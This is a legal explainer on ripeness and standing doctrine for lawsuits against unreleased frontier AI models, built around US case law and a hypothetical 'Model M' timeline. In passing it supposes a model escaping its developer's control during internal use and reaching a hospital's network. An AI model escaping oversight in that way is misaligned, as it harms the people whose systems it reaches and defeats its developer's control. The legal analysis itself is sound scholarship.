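# Ripeness and the timing of lawsuits against unreleased frontier AI models

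## Why can a lawsuit over an unreleased AI model be both too early and too late?

Ripeness is a rule of American law under which a court refuses to decide a dispute that has not yet developed far enough. Lawyers mostly argue about it when a business challenges a new government regulation. It has also started to matter for artificial intelligence, because some people want judges to stop companies from building or releasing certain frontier models before those models hurt anyone. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

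Someone who sues before a developer releases a model outside the company is asking a judge to act on a prediction. The model might turn out to be harmless, or the developer might add safeguards or shelve it, so a judge can reasonably answer that there is nothing to decide yet. If the person suing waits for the release, they will have better evidence but perhaps nothing left to protect. A court cannot undo the theft of a hospital's patient records, and nobody can recall a model's files once they are on thousands of private computers. The same claim can therefore be unripe before release and useless soon after it. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, a legal news article from September 2026, addresses whether anyone can sue "before disaster strikes", and its headline gives the lawyers' answer as "Not So Fast".

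### From plan to release

The developer of a frontier model first decides how much computing power to use, what data to train on and what it hopes the model will be able to do. Outsiders can watch data centers go up and read interviews with executives, but they learn little from either about a particular model. During training, which takes weeks or months, the developer's computers adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Even the existence of a training run can be a business secret. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists early news of a new run among the sensitive facts that disclosure could reveal to competitors.

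At this point, the public gets only general information. OpenAI, for instance, has published a governance framework that explains how its safety practices fit Californian and European rules, and anyone can read it before a given model exists. The company has also argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. A judge could read such a document while the model was still in training, if somebody outside the company had a copy.

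During safety testing, the developer tries to find out what the model can do, including whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. Some results become public before the model is released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, announced that the model Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without step-by-step human guidance. Anthropic likewise disclosed a large jump in the hacking ability of its Mythos model before releasing it, as Charnock and colleagues note. A few chosen outsiders get access that the public, including anyone preparing a lawsuit, does not. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes how four research organizations, Apollo Research,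 Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models and safeguards on site, under agreed rules about what they may publish.

Internal deployment begins when the developer's own staff and systems start using the model, which happens after testing or, often, before testing is complete. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats this as a separate stage between research and external deployment. It assigns isolated computing environments to research, alignment tests and close monitoring to internal deployment, and protection against large-scale misuse to the period after release. In practice the stages overlap. Anthropic's staff used Mythos widely in the later part of its development, and Charnock and colleagues report that the staff estimated an average fourfold gain in productivity.

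Internal deployment is the hardest stage for outsiders to observe, and it may be riskier than it sounds. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let a model change experimental code or launch training runs. Internal use doesn't produce the user complaints, testing by researchers and news coverage that follow a release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that far less is known about how companies decide to deploy models internally than about how they decide to release them, and that some researchers suspect there is often no real procedure for internal deployment.

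California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require limited disclosure. Companies must provide quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use and report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. But the summaries are confidential, and Kwon and Casper found no independent check on them in either law. They contrast this with nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site, and with drug companies, which must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) their trial protocols before testing begins. They also describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee internal systems, but only oversight could force companies to provide it. Plaintiffs face a similar problem because they normally get a defendant's internal documents only if their suit survives an early motion to dismiss.

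Developers can release a model in several ways. In a hosted release, the parameters stay on the developer's servers and users send requests over the internet, so the developer can restrict the model or switch it off later. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the parameters, and nobody can recall the copies afterward. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also lists gradual and gated releases, in which access widens over time or goes only to approved users. A court order to withdraw a hosted model can still prevent future harm, but an order to unpublish open weights would affect few copies beyond the developer's own.

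### Standing, ripeness and mootness

Before a court considers who is right, it determines whether it may decide the dispute. Lawyers call the conditions for this justiciability. The legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky points out that the Supreme Court created these rules itself and that the text of the Constitution mentions none of them. Standing, ripeness and mootness matter most here, and the example of a tree is enough to explain them.

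Suppose two neighbors own an old oak on the line between their gardens, and one of them wants to cut it down. The other has standing to sue, because the tree is partly hers and she will lose it. A stranger who likes oaks and walks past every morning does not have standing. If the first neighbor has only grumbled that he might cut the tree down some year, even the co-owner's suit is unripe, since he may never do it. The suit becomes ripe once he has booked a crew for Tuesday. By Tuesday evening the tree has been cut down, and her request for an order to spare it is moot because no order could save it.

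The legal definitions are similar but stricter. The Supreme Court restated the test for standing in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). The plaintiff must show an injury that has happened or likely will, that the defendant likely caused or will cause it, and that a court order would likely remedy it. The opinion quotes Justice Scalia's shorter version, "What's it to you?" For ripeness, the Court asks whether a claim depends on "contingent future events that may not occur as anticipated". It used those words in *Trump v. New York* (2020), when it turned away a challenge to a plan for counting the population because nobody yet knew how the plan would work out.

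Ripeness and mootness concern when a plaintiff can sue, while standing concerns who can sue. FindLaw's *The Ripeness Doctrine* nevertheless suggests that ripeness has more in common with standing than with mootness, and this seems right for an unreleased model. A threatened injury counts for standing only if it is imminent, meaning near enough and likely enough to treat as an injury now. If the injury depends on a release that may never happen, the plaintiff will probably fail on both standing and ripeness for the same reason. *Prudence or Abdication*, a law review article, explains that part of ripeness comes from the Constitution, while another part is discretionary and lets judges put off a case that they have the power to hear.

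### What the plaintiff asks for, and where

The co-owner of the oak can ask for damages and an injunction. Damages are money for a loss, and she can claim them after the tree has come down, so mootness does not end that part of her case. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and she needs one before Tuesday. A full trial takes far longer than that, so she would ask for a preliminary injunction, which keeps things as they are while the court decides who is right.

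People who fear a frontier model mostly want injunctions. Damages may make developers more careful, but they come after the harm, and no company could pay them if the harm were large enough.

Plaintiffs seeking a preliminary injunction can persuade a judge that their case is urgent and still lose for lack of standing, as happened in the 2024 FDA case. Doctors and medical associations who opposed abortion sued in 2022 over the FDA's approval and regulation of mifepristone, an abortion drug, and asked for a preliminary injunction. A federal trial judge found that they would likely win, that they would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime and that an order would serve the public interest. In 2023 he issued an order that would in effect have taken the drug off the market, but the Supreme Court suspended it before that happened. In June 2024 the Court held unanimously that the plaintiffs had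 no standing to sue.

That was a federal court, and Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". They do not give advice on hypothetical questions, and they refused George Washington's request for advice in 1793. Article III does not bind state courts. In *ASARCO Inc. v. Kadish* (1989), available from Justia, taxpayers and a teachers' association had asked the Arizona courts to strike down a state law on mineral leases. Four justices of the US Supreme Court thought a federal court would have dismissed the suit at the outset, because whether winning would lower anyone's taxes or raise anyone's salary was speculative. The Arizona Supreme Court had ruled for the plaintiffs anyway, and the US Supreme Court upheld its judgment. State courts have their own limits on who may sue and when, but the choice of court can decide whether a claim gets a hearing.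 The four nonprofits that sued five AI developers in November 2026 filed in a state court in San Francisco, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

### Who sues whom

The timing problem is worst when members of the public sue a developer. They don't need a regulation or official decision to challenge, because they claim that the company's own conduct will injure them. But without one, only the company's plan sets a date for the dispute, and the company can change that plan or keep it secret.

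A state attorney general is in a better position to sue a developer than a private plaintiff is, because the attorney general acts for the public under state statutes and, in state court, often does not need to show a personal injury. If the developer has already broken a duty to report or publish something, the case does not depend on a forecast.

Members of the public can also sue a government agency over what it has permitted, but they usually need a final agency action, meaning a completed decision with legal consequences. In the mifepristone case, which was a suit of this kind, the Court said that standing is "substantially more difficult" to establish for people who object to how the government regulates somebody else. It also rejected the argument that the plaintiffs must have standing because otherwise nobody would. So it is quite possible that the government will make a decision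 about a frontier model that no member of the public can challenge in federal court.

Finally, a developer can sue the government over a rule or order that restricts it. Standing is usually easy to show, because the rule governs the developer's own conduct. Modern ripeness law also developed around such suits, beginning with *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), in which drug companies won the right to challenge a labeling rule before the government had punished anyone under it. As a result, a company can often challenge a rule well before the people who fear its product can sue over the product.

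### Model M

A hypothetical case with fixed dates makes the timing problem easier to understand. The developer of Model M, a frontier model, says nothing about it publicly until it announces the release. The release is hosted, but an open-weight release is also worth considering.

| Date | Event | What outsiders know | A suit filed that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Training starts | At most rumors | Premature: nobody knows what the model will be able to do |
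| 1 April | Training ends | At most rumors | Premature: the model exists, but its abilities are still uncertain |
| 15 April | Tests show a dangerous capability | Nothing, unless an employee talks | Less speculative, but the developer may never release the model |
| 1 May | Staff use begins | Nothing, unless an employee talks | Already late for harm from staff use, still early for harm from release |
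| 1 June | Developer announces release for 15 June | The date, and perhaps the test results | Probably the best moment, with 14 days left |
| 15 June | Release | The model itself | Late for harm already done; an order can still stop a hosted model, but cannot recall open weights |

The evidence of danger exists for 61 days before the release, and the public doesn't know about it for the first 47. The state reporting laws do little to shorten that delay. If the developer files its quarterly summary at the end of June, officials learn that staff have been using Model M two weeks after the public has started using it. A bad test result would probably not count as a reportable incident.

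Whether a suit is too late also depends on which harm the plaintiff fears. Suppose a hospital somehow learns of the test result and sues on 5 May. If it fears that Model M will escape the developer's control during internal use and get into the hospital's network, the risky activity began four days earlier. If it fears that criminals will use the model after release, the developer can reply that it has not decided to release it. The hospital could face both objections, that it sued too late and too early, at the same hearing.

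By 1 June the second objection is much weaker, but two weeks is very little time for a lawsuit. A judge can issue a short-term emergency order within days, but the hospital would already need evidence that the danger is real, and the developer still holds most of it.

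## How do federal courts decide whether a dispute is ripe?

Federal judges decide ripeness by asking whether they know enough to rule on the issue now (fitness) and what the parties would suffer if they had to wait (hardship). The test comes from a 1967 dispute over drug labels, in which companies had to obey a new government rule or risk prosecution. People who fear an AI model face no such choice, so the test suits them less well.

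### The "every time" rule

In 1962 Congress required makers of prescription drugs to print each drug's "established name", now usually called the generic name, prominently on the label and in type at least half as large as the brand name. Congress wanted doctors and patients to know that many familiar brands were identical to cheaper drugs, as Justice Harlan explained in *Abbott Laboratories et al. v. Gardner* (1967). The Commissioner of Food and Drugs then issued a regulation requiring the generic name to accompany the brand name every time the brand name appeared, both on labels and in advertisements.

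Thirty-seven manufacturers and their trade association, whose members made more than 90% of the country's prescription drugs, sued before the government had enforced the rule against anyone. They argued that the statute did not let the Commissioner require the generic name every time. A trial judge agreed. The appeals court reversed without ruling on the statute, because it thought that nobody could challenge such a regulation before enforcement and that no real controversy existed yet.

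The Supreme Court ruled five to three that the companies had not sued too early. Harlan presumed that people can challenge a completed agency decision in court unless Congress clearly intended otherwise, and he found no such intent in the food and drug statute. But the suit also had to be ripe. He wrote that ripeness keeps courts out of abstract arguments over policy and stops them from interfering with an agency before it has settled on a decision and people have felt the effects.

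Fitness was easy to show. Both sides treated the case as a question about what Congress had meant and had asked the trial judge to rule without a trial, so nobody needed evidence about how the rule worked in practice. The agency's decision was also final. It had published a proposal, considered comments and issued a rule that took effect at once, and its lawyer had told the trial court that it expected compliance.

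On hardship, Harlan reasoned that companies would either have to change all their labels and advertisements, destroy printed stock and buy new type, or carry on as before and risk criminal and civil penalties for selling "misbranded" drugs. A prosecution could damage public confidence in a drug maker even if the company later won. He thought it unreasonable to make companies break the rule to find out whether it was valid.

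The government objected that expense alone did not justify a suit, and promised to use only civil enforcement. Harlan replied that the companies faced more than expense, and that a promise made after they sued could not defeat the suit. The government also feared that early suits would slow enforcement, but Harlan answered that one case involving nearly the whole industry would probably speed it up, and that filing a suit did not suspend the rule. Justice Fortas, in dissent, thought the majority had "opened Pandora's box", because companies could now seek injunctions against programs that protect the public. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the "every time" rule was lawful.

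### Two cosmetics cases from the same day

On 22 May 1967, the Supreme Court also decided two cases in which the cosmetics industry challenged several regulations on color additives. Both cases involved the same agency, the same industry and the same kind of legal argument, but the results differed.

Manufacturers needed the FDA to certify batches of color additives. One regulation let the Commissioner suspend that service for any company that refused FDA employees free access to its facilities, processes and formulas. The companies pointed out that the FDA had long asked Congress for this inspection power, and that Congress had granted it only for prescription drugs. In *Toilet Goods Association v. Gardner* (1967), Justice Harlan accepted that the regulation was final and that the companies had raised a legal question, but he held that their challenge was not ripe.

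Justice Harlan reasoned that the Commissioner *might* order an inspection, but nobody knew when, or how he would justify it. Whether the statute allowed such an order depended partly on what enforcement problems the FDA faced and how well it protected trade secrets. A judge could understand those matters better by reviewing an actual inspection. The companies also did not have to do anything yet. A company that turned an inspector away would at most lose certification temporarily, and it could promptly challenge that before the agency and then in court. Harlan acknowledged in a footnote that losing certification could hurt a manufacturer with few certified additives in stock, but nobody had given the Court evidence of this.

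In *Gardner v. Toilet Goods Association, Inc.* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a challenge to three rules on color additives was ripe. One rule extended the definition of color additives to diluents, the substances manufacturers mix with a color to thin it. Another added certain cosmetics to the definition, and the third narrowed an exemption for hair dyes. The rules applied automatically, without any agency decision about a particular company, and manufacturers had to start testing, paperwork and record-keeping or face extensive penalties.

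A final decision and a legal question were not enough to make a dispute ripe, because the harm from waiting also mattered. A hair dye company could sue early because it had to change its practices immediately, but a company worried about inspections could wait until an inspector arrived. The inspection case would have been much harder if waiting had meant permanently losing trade secrets. *Toilet Goods* usually hurts plaintiffs who sue early, but Justice Harlan relied on the fact that "no irremediable adverse consequences" would follow from a later challenge. If a dangerous model is released with open weights, a later challenge can't undo the consequences.

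### How much uncertainty is too much?

In the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974), the Supreme Court considered a law to combine much of the property of several bankrupt railroads in the northeastern United States into a new system. Creditors and shareholders claimed that the transfer would take their property without fair payment. Justice Brennan held that this claim was ripe even though no property had been transferred and the transfer date was unknown. The law required a special court to order the transfer, so the delay didn't matter. Because ripeness is a question of timing, he also considered the circumstances when the Supreme Court decided the case, not only what the trial court had known.

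In *Texas v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Texas had sued too early. A Texas law let state officials appoint a master or a management team to oversee a failing school district, and the state wanted a court to declare that these appointments did not need federal approval under the Voting Rights Act. Texas could not name a district where it expected to make an appointment, and its officials would try milder measures first. Justice Scalia wrote for the Court that the claim depended too much on events that might never happen. Texas argued that the uncertainty itself intruded on its authority as a state, but the Court found this too abstract to count as hardship.

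*Ohio Forestry Association v. Sierra Club*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1998, is probably the closest of these cases to a dispute over an unreleased model. The US Forest Service had adopted a plan for the Wayne National Forest in Ohio that made 126,000 acres available for logging. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, argued that the plan allowed too much logging and clear-cutting. The plan did not itself authorize anyone to cut trees. The Forest Service first had to choose a site and a cutting method, study the environmental effects, notify the public and hear objections. People could then challenge that particular timber sale in court.

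Justice Breyer, again for a unanimous Court, considered three factors:

- whether delay would cause the plaintiffs hardship;
- whether a ruling now would interfere with work that the agency still had to do;
- whether the court would benefit from more facts.

All of the factors favored waiting. The plan did not force the Sierra Club to change its behavior, and the group would have "ample opportunity" to sue when a sale was near. The Forest Service might revise the plan in the meantime. A judge reviewing a particular sale would also know which trees were at stake, and would not have to study a whole forest to rule on logging that might never happen. The Sierra Club argued that suing once over the plan would be cheaper than suing over each sale, but Breyer did not think the cost of litigation was enough to make the case ripe.

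He mentioned an exception. If an agency skips a required environmental study, anyone injured by the omission can sue immediately. That claim "can never get riper" because the failure is already complete, whatever happens to the trees afterward. A plaintiff who could show that a developer skipped a legally required safety procedure would want to make the same argument.

*National Park Hospitality Association v. Department of the Interior* (2003) shows that even a business that deals directly with an agency can sue too early. Companies that run hotels and restaurants in national parks have contracts with the National Park Service. The Service issued a regulation saying that a federal law on contract disputes did not cover those contracts, and the companies' association challenged it. Justice Thomas noted that the Service did not administer that law, so the regulation amounted to the agency's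 opinion about what the law covered. The companies could operate as before and raise the issue when a real dispute arose. They said they needed an answer to decide how much to bid for contracts. Thomas replied that if uncertainty about the law counted as hardship, courts would soon be giving legal advice to anyone who requested it.

The ruling seems a little hard on the companies. They had a final regulation and a purely legal question, which was enough to show fitness in *Abbott*, and Breyer argued in dissent that the uncertainty was already affecting their bids. But the majority's view is the law, which is a problem for anyone whose main complaint about a future AI model is that they can't plan around it.

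### What changed in 2025 and 2026?

The Court has not announced a new ripeness test in the past two years. It has been fairly generous to plaintiffs who can point to current pressure or damage, but strict with those preparing for a decision that nobody has made yet.

The Supreme Court took a generous view of standing in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025). It allowed fuel producers to challenge the federal approval of California's vehicle emission rules, even though the rules applied to carmakers, because they would predictably reduce fuel sales. In *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (January 2026), the Court let a candidate challenge the rules for counting votes without showing that they would make him lose the election. A commentator quoted by NPR's Lopez (2026) welcomed the ruling, arguing that waiting for provable harm delays the legal fight until after people have voted.

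The U.S. Supreme Court's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) dealt more directly with timing. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. He demanded 28 categories of documents, including the names, addresses and employers of many donors. He argued that the group had no legal duty to comply until a state court enforced the subpoena, so the lower federal courts found no injury yet. A unanimous Court, in an opinion by Justice Gorsuch, held that the injury began when the attorney general made the demand, whether or not he ever enforced it, because donors may stop giving as soon as they hear that the state has demanded their names.

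The attorney general in *First Choice* had compared the case to disputes over land, in which an owner must usually wait for the local authority's final decision before claiming that a regulation has taken the property. inversecondemnation's *SCOTUS Gives Takings Ripeness Hints in First Amendment Opinion* (2026), a post on a property law blog, points out that the Court rejected the comparison. The group's injury was to its freedom of association, which a threat can damage immediately, so a person who merely worries about what an AI model may do has a weaker argument.

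Four months later, the Court was much stricter. In March 2026, President Trump had signed an executive order on elections. He told the Department of Homeland Security to compile lists of citizens for the states and the Postal Service to propose new rules for mail ballots. Twenty-three states and the District of Columbia sued four days later. In June, a trial judge ruled for them and blocked the order in those states for the midterm elections. In *Trump v. California* (2026), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court suspended that ruling during the appeal because the states probably had neither standing nor a ripe claim.

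The majority said that the states' argument about mail ballots required the trial judge to guess whether the Postal Service would propose a rule, how it would respond to comments, whether it would issue a final rule, what that rule would contain and whether it would harm the states. The states had already spent money preparing. The majority accepted that this can be a reasonable reaction, but held that people can't create an injury by spending money on a threat that is still speculative. Here it relied on *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the leading case on how certain a future injury must be.

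The states also said they faced a dilemma like the drug companies'. The president had told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting officials who issue ballots to ineligible voters, and the states feared prosecution if they ignored the new lists. The majority replied that the order did not require the states to use the lists.

Much of this reasoning came from *Trump v. New York* (2020). The president had asked for figures that would let him exclude immigrants without legal status, where feasible, from the count that determines each state's seats in the House of Representatives. Several states feared losing seats and federal money, but the Court found that nobody could predict how many people he would be able to exclude. Justice Jackson objected in 2026 that the two cases differed. The government had admitted in 2020 that it could not feasibly carry out the plan as written. In 2026 the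 deadlines were firm, election officials were already diverting time from their planned training, and the Postal Service had published the proposed rule on 2 June, before the trial judge ruled.

The publication didn't help the states because the majority judged standing by the facts on the day they sued. That is hard to reconcile with the railroad case, in which later events helped make a claim ripe. The two rulings can both be valid, since the first concerns standing and the second ripeness, but a plaintiff is safer filing after the important event, or filing again once it has happened.

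Jackson also described a timing problem that applies well beyond elections. The Court often refuses to let federal judges change election rules shortly before a vote, so a state that waits to sue may be too late. Now it could also sue too early, and the government could exploit this because it controls when a rule becomes final. Justice Sotomayor added that the government could not "have it both ways" by calling its plans too uncertain to challenge while insisting that delaying them would cause it serious harm. An AI developer might similarly argue that it hasn't decided to release its model and that an order against releasing it would be ruinous.

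Lower courts will probably follow the reasoning in *Trump v. California*, although it was a provisional ruling about the government's own internal instructions and three of the nine justices dissented.

The Supreme Court may soon say more about ripeness in a case from University Heights, Ohio. In 2021, Daniel Grand, an Orthodox Jew, invited about a dozen neighbors to pray at his home there. The city ordered him to stop using the house as a synagogue, and the mayor threatened legal action. Grand canceled the gathering, paid $400 to apply for a permit and hired a lawyer for a hostile hearing, then withdrew the application. When he sued, the lower courts held his claims unripe because the city had never made a final decision. NACo's *Grand v. City University Heights*, a summary for county governments, calls this the question of finality and reports that the Supreme Court took the case on 30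 June. BJC's *Grand v. City of University Heights*, a case page from a religious liberty group that sides with Grand on timing, lists the argument for 9 December 2026.

The Algemeiner's *Supreme Court to Hear Case Over Orthodox Jewish Prayer Gatherings* (2026) reports the city's answer that Grand cut short a process that might have ended with a finding that he needed no permit. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner* (2026) focuses instead on his specific complaint. An owner who objects to a refusal has to wait for it, but Grand objects to the order, the fee and the hearing, all of which have already happened and none of which a permit would undo.

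If the Court accepts that distinction, people whom a developer has already harmed, for instance through internal use of a model, might be able to sue without waiting for a release. The distinction would do much less for people who object to the release itself, because the developer hasn't yet decided to release the model.

### Constitutional limit or judicial discretion?

Judges have never quite settled where ripeness comes from. In *Abbott*, Justice Harlan based it on judges' discretion to refuse injunctions and declaratory judgments. A declaratory judgment states the parties' rights without ordering anyone to act. Judges had traditionally been reluctant to grant either remedy against agencies in disputes that were not ripe. Later opinions added Article III as a source. In the 2003 national parks case, Justice Thomas wrote that ripeness came from both Article III and judicial discretion,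 and that a court could raise it even if neither side had.

Then the Court began to doubt the discretionary half, which lawyers often call prudential ripeness. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), an anti-abortion group wanted to challenge an Ohio law against false statements in election campaigns. A congressman had already filed a complaint under that law over the group's statements about him, and the group planned to make similar statements about other candidates. The Court unanimously found the threat of enforcement credible enough for standing. When the other side argued that judges should still decline the case for prudential reasons, Justice Thomas wrote for the Court that this was in some tension with a federal court's "virtually unflagging" duty to decide cases within its power. The Court did not decide whether the doctrine should survive, because the group easily satisfied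 fitness and hardship.

It is still unsettled whether federal courts can dismiss a case as unripe for prudential reasons when they have the power to hear it. *Prudence or Abdication* recounts that the appeals court in *First Choice* cited prudential concerns when it turned the nonprofit away, since the group could make its constitutional arguments in state court. The Supreme Court reversed, but because the group had standing. In *Trump v. California*, the majority discussed ripeness only as a limit on the power of federal courts and did not mention *Abbott*. The Department of Justice has suggested that courts use Article III to decide whether they have the power to hear a case, and consider fitness and hardship only when deciding whether to grant an injunction or a declaratory judgment. The department was arguing as an advocate in a case about something else, but its proposal is close to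 what Harlan wrote in 1967.

A court has no power to hear a claim that is unripe under Article III, however much the plaintiff stands to lose and even if the defendant wants a ruling. The defendant can raise the problem late, so a plaintiff who won at trial can lose the judgment on appeal. If the claim is unripe only on prudential grounds, the hardship of waiting may persuade the judge to hear the case. Congress can also require courts to hear such cases, but it can't override an Article III limit.

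Prudential ripeness is an extra reason to dismiss a case that the court could otherwise hear. Severe hardship may persuade a judge not to dismiss for that reason, but it doesn't turn a speculative injury into the real one that Article III requires. Abolishing the doctrine would therefore help only plaintiffs whose injury is already sufficiently certain. The Justice Department's version might not help people who fear an AI model even if their injury is sufficiently certain, because they want an injunction.

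### Model M on three dates

Suppose a patient fears that criminals will use Model M to steal her medical records from a hospital's servers. She sues the developer in federal court to stop the model's release. Assume some law gives her a claim, so only the timing is in dispute.

The fitness and hardship test needs some adjustment because it developed in cases about government decisions. The concern about interfering with an agency's work doesn't obviously apply to a suit against a company, although a judge may still hesitate to review a company's unfinished plan. The patient also doesn't face the drug companies' dilemma, because nobody is ordering her to do anything. Her hardship has to come from what the model may do to her.

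On 1 January, the developer has just started training the model and the plaintiff has heard rumors, so a judge would have only guesses to examine. The only hardships she can claim are anxiety and the cost of an identity-theft monitoring service, and after *Trump v. California*, that cost won't help her. Her claim is unripe under any version of the test.

Suppose that by 15 April the tests have shown a dangerous capability, and an employee tells the plaintiff about it. The dispute is now more fit for judicial decision, since a judge could look at what the model did. But the developer hasn't decided whether to release the model, what safeguards to use, or whether to publish the parameters. The Sierra Club was in roughly this position when it challenged a forest plan before any particular timber sale had been approved.

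The patient's hardship argument is stronger than the Sierra Club's was. The Forest Service had to announce each sale and hear objections before any logging, so the group was sure of another chance to sue. The patient has no such assurance, because nothing obliges Model M's developer to give her notice. A judge who sees ripeness as mainly discretionary might take that seriously, but one who follows *Trump v. California* will probably find that her claim still depends on too many guesses and dismiss it before weighing hardship. If she files anyway and the developer announces the release on 1 June, she may have to file again.

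As of 1 June the release has a date, so the developer can no longer say that it has made no decision. It could still postpone, so the release isn't inevitable as the railroad transfer was. The developer will also argue that the case depends on facts as well as law, and that a court could decide it better once people have used the model. The court reasoned that way in the inspection case, but the companies there lost little by waiting. If the release is open-weight, waiting would leave the patient without any useful court order. If it is hosted, a judge could more reasonably wait.

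Her objection to the release is therefore probably ripe on 1 June, at least for open weights. She still has to show that someone is likely to use this model against this hospital soon.

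## How likely and how near must a future harm be?

The patient who sues over Model M could lose before the judge considers fitness and hardship. Federal courts often dismiss early suits for lack of standing because the plaintiff faces no imminent injury. No fixed percentage makes an injury imminent. In 2006 one appeals court found that a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 200,000 was enough for standing, and less than two years later the same court denied standing to a group that claimed a larger risk of death.

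### Why judges stop at standing

Federal judges have to check that a plaintiff has standing even if the defendant doesn't object. In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), a consumer group challenged a federal rule on tire-pressure warning lights. The agency had not disputed the group's standing, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that it had to examine standing anyway. A judge who finds no imminent injury when checking standing has no reason to consider ripeness.

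Judges can often treat the same facts as a question of either standing or ripeness. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, the appeals court dismissed the anti-abortion group's suit as unripe, and the Supreme Court then asked whether the group's injury was imminent enough for standing. In *United States of America v. State of Hawaii* (2026), a federal trial judge dismissed a suit for lack of standing and, in support, cited the Ohio logging case, which was about ripeness.

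Whether a court treats the problem as one of standing or ripeness still matters to the plaintiff, because the usual test for standing doesn't consider the hardship of delaying review, as ripeness does. The standing test therefore has no obvious place for the best argument against an open-weight release, which is that nobody can reverse it.

### "Certainly impending" or "substantial risk"?

In 2008 Congress made it easier for the US government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who talked to such people sued the same day. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that they had no standing. Justice Alito wrote that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that the appeals court had been wrong to accept an "objectively reasonable likelihood". The plaintiffs' fear would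 come true only if:

- the government decided to target their foreign contacts;
- it used the new law and not one of its other surveillance powers;
- a special court approved its procedures;
- it succeeded in intercepting the contacts' communications;
- the plaintiffs' own calls or emails were among them.

Alito gave no probabilities, but arithmetic shows why long chains tend to fail. If each step had an 80% chance of following from the one before, all five would happen only about 33% of the time. The patient's chain is about as long. The developer has to release Model M, and criminals have to get around its safeguards, prefer it to other tools, attack her hospital, and get her records.

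At the hearing, someone suggested that the government could tell the judge privately whether it was intercepting the plaintiffs' communications. Alito rejected this, partly because a terrorist could then sue to find out whether he was under surveillance. An AI developer couldn't make that argument, but Alito also said that plaintiffs must prove their own standing and that the government need not disprove it. A developer with many unpublished test results would certainly cite that.

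In a footnote, Alito conceded that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, but said that the plaintiffs hadn't shown that either. A year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List*, the Court said that a future injury may suffice if it is "certainly impending" or if there is a "substantial risk" that it will occur. SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List, Clapper footnote 5* (2014) points out that any certainly impending injury is also a substantial risk, so in practice plaintiffs need to show only a substantial risk. It adds that the Court left some room to be stricter or looser in other settings by tying its conclusion to the circumstances of the case.

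This reading seems right, but not all judges have dropped the stricter wording. The Hawaii judge wrote in 2026 that an imminent injury must be "certainly impending". A careful plaintiff will argue that she meets both tests.

In the 2024 mifepristone case, the Supreme Court said plaintiffs must show "a predictable chain of events" leading from the government's action to their injury, a phrase state officials quoted to another court in a *Notice of Supplemental Authority*. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, the Court found the plaintiffs' claimed economic losses too speculative or too remote to attribute to the FDA.

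Predictability seems to matter more than the number of steps between the defendant's conduct and the harm. A long chain of physical causes can be enough, but even a short chain may fail if it depends on a stranger's choice. This makes it harder to sue over the fear that criminals will misuse a model. A plaintiff who fears that a model will escape its developer's control doesn't have to predict what a criminal will do, but she relies on technical assumptions that are hard to check against experience.

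### Small risks that were enough

Elk Grove, a village in Illinois that often flooded, sued to stop the Army Corps of Engineers from permitting a radio tower near a creek. The village said that the tower's concrete base would reduce drainage, and that floods cost it money for sandbags and overtime. In *Village of Elk Grove Village v. Evans* (1993), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, held that "even a small probability of injury" could support a suit, as long as the order requested would reduce that probability. The court didn't require the village to put a number on the probability, but it stressed that the village was "in the path of a potential flood" and was not complaining of a loss spread thinly over the whole public.

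A decade later, Michael Baur, who ate meat regularly, sued the Department of Agriculture for allowing people to eat cattle that had been too sick to walk but passed an inspection after slaughter. He feared catching the fatal human form of mad cow disease. More than ten years of testing had not found the disease in American cattle, and the trial judge dismissed his claim as speculative. In *Baur v. Veneman* (2003), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, revived the claim by two votes to one.

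The majority reasoned that the more severe the harm, the lower the probability a plaintiff needs to show. Because the disease was deadly and incurable, even a moderate increase in risk might be enough. The majority also treated exposure to the risk as the injury, so Baur didn't have to show that he was about to fall ill. Judge Pooler dissented, arguing that this view would let anyone sue NASA for doing too little about meteorites.

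*Baur* is probably the most useful of these rulings for people who fear an AI catastrophe, since that harm could hardly be more severe. But the court limited its holding to food and drug safety. Baur was also already eating beef, while nobody outside the developer is using an unreleased model. A plaintiff could say that internal deployment already exposes her, but she would have to explain how a model running on the developer's computers puts her at risk.

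The case with actual figures concerns methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had exempted some uses from an international ban. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that the EPA had allowed too much and that the extra ultraviolet light would give some NRDC members skin cancer.

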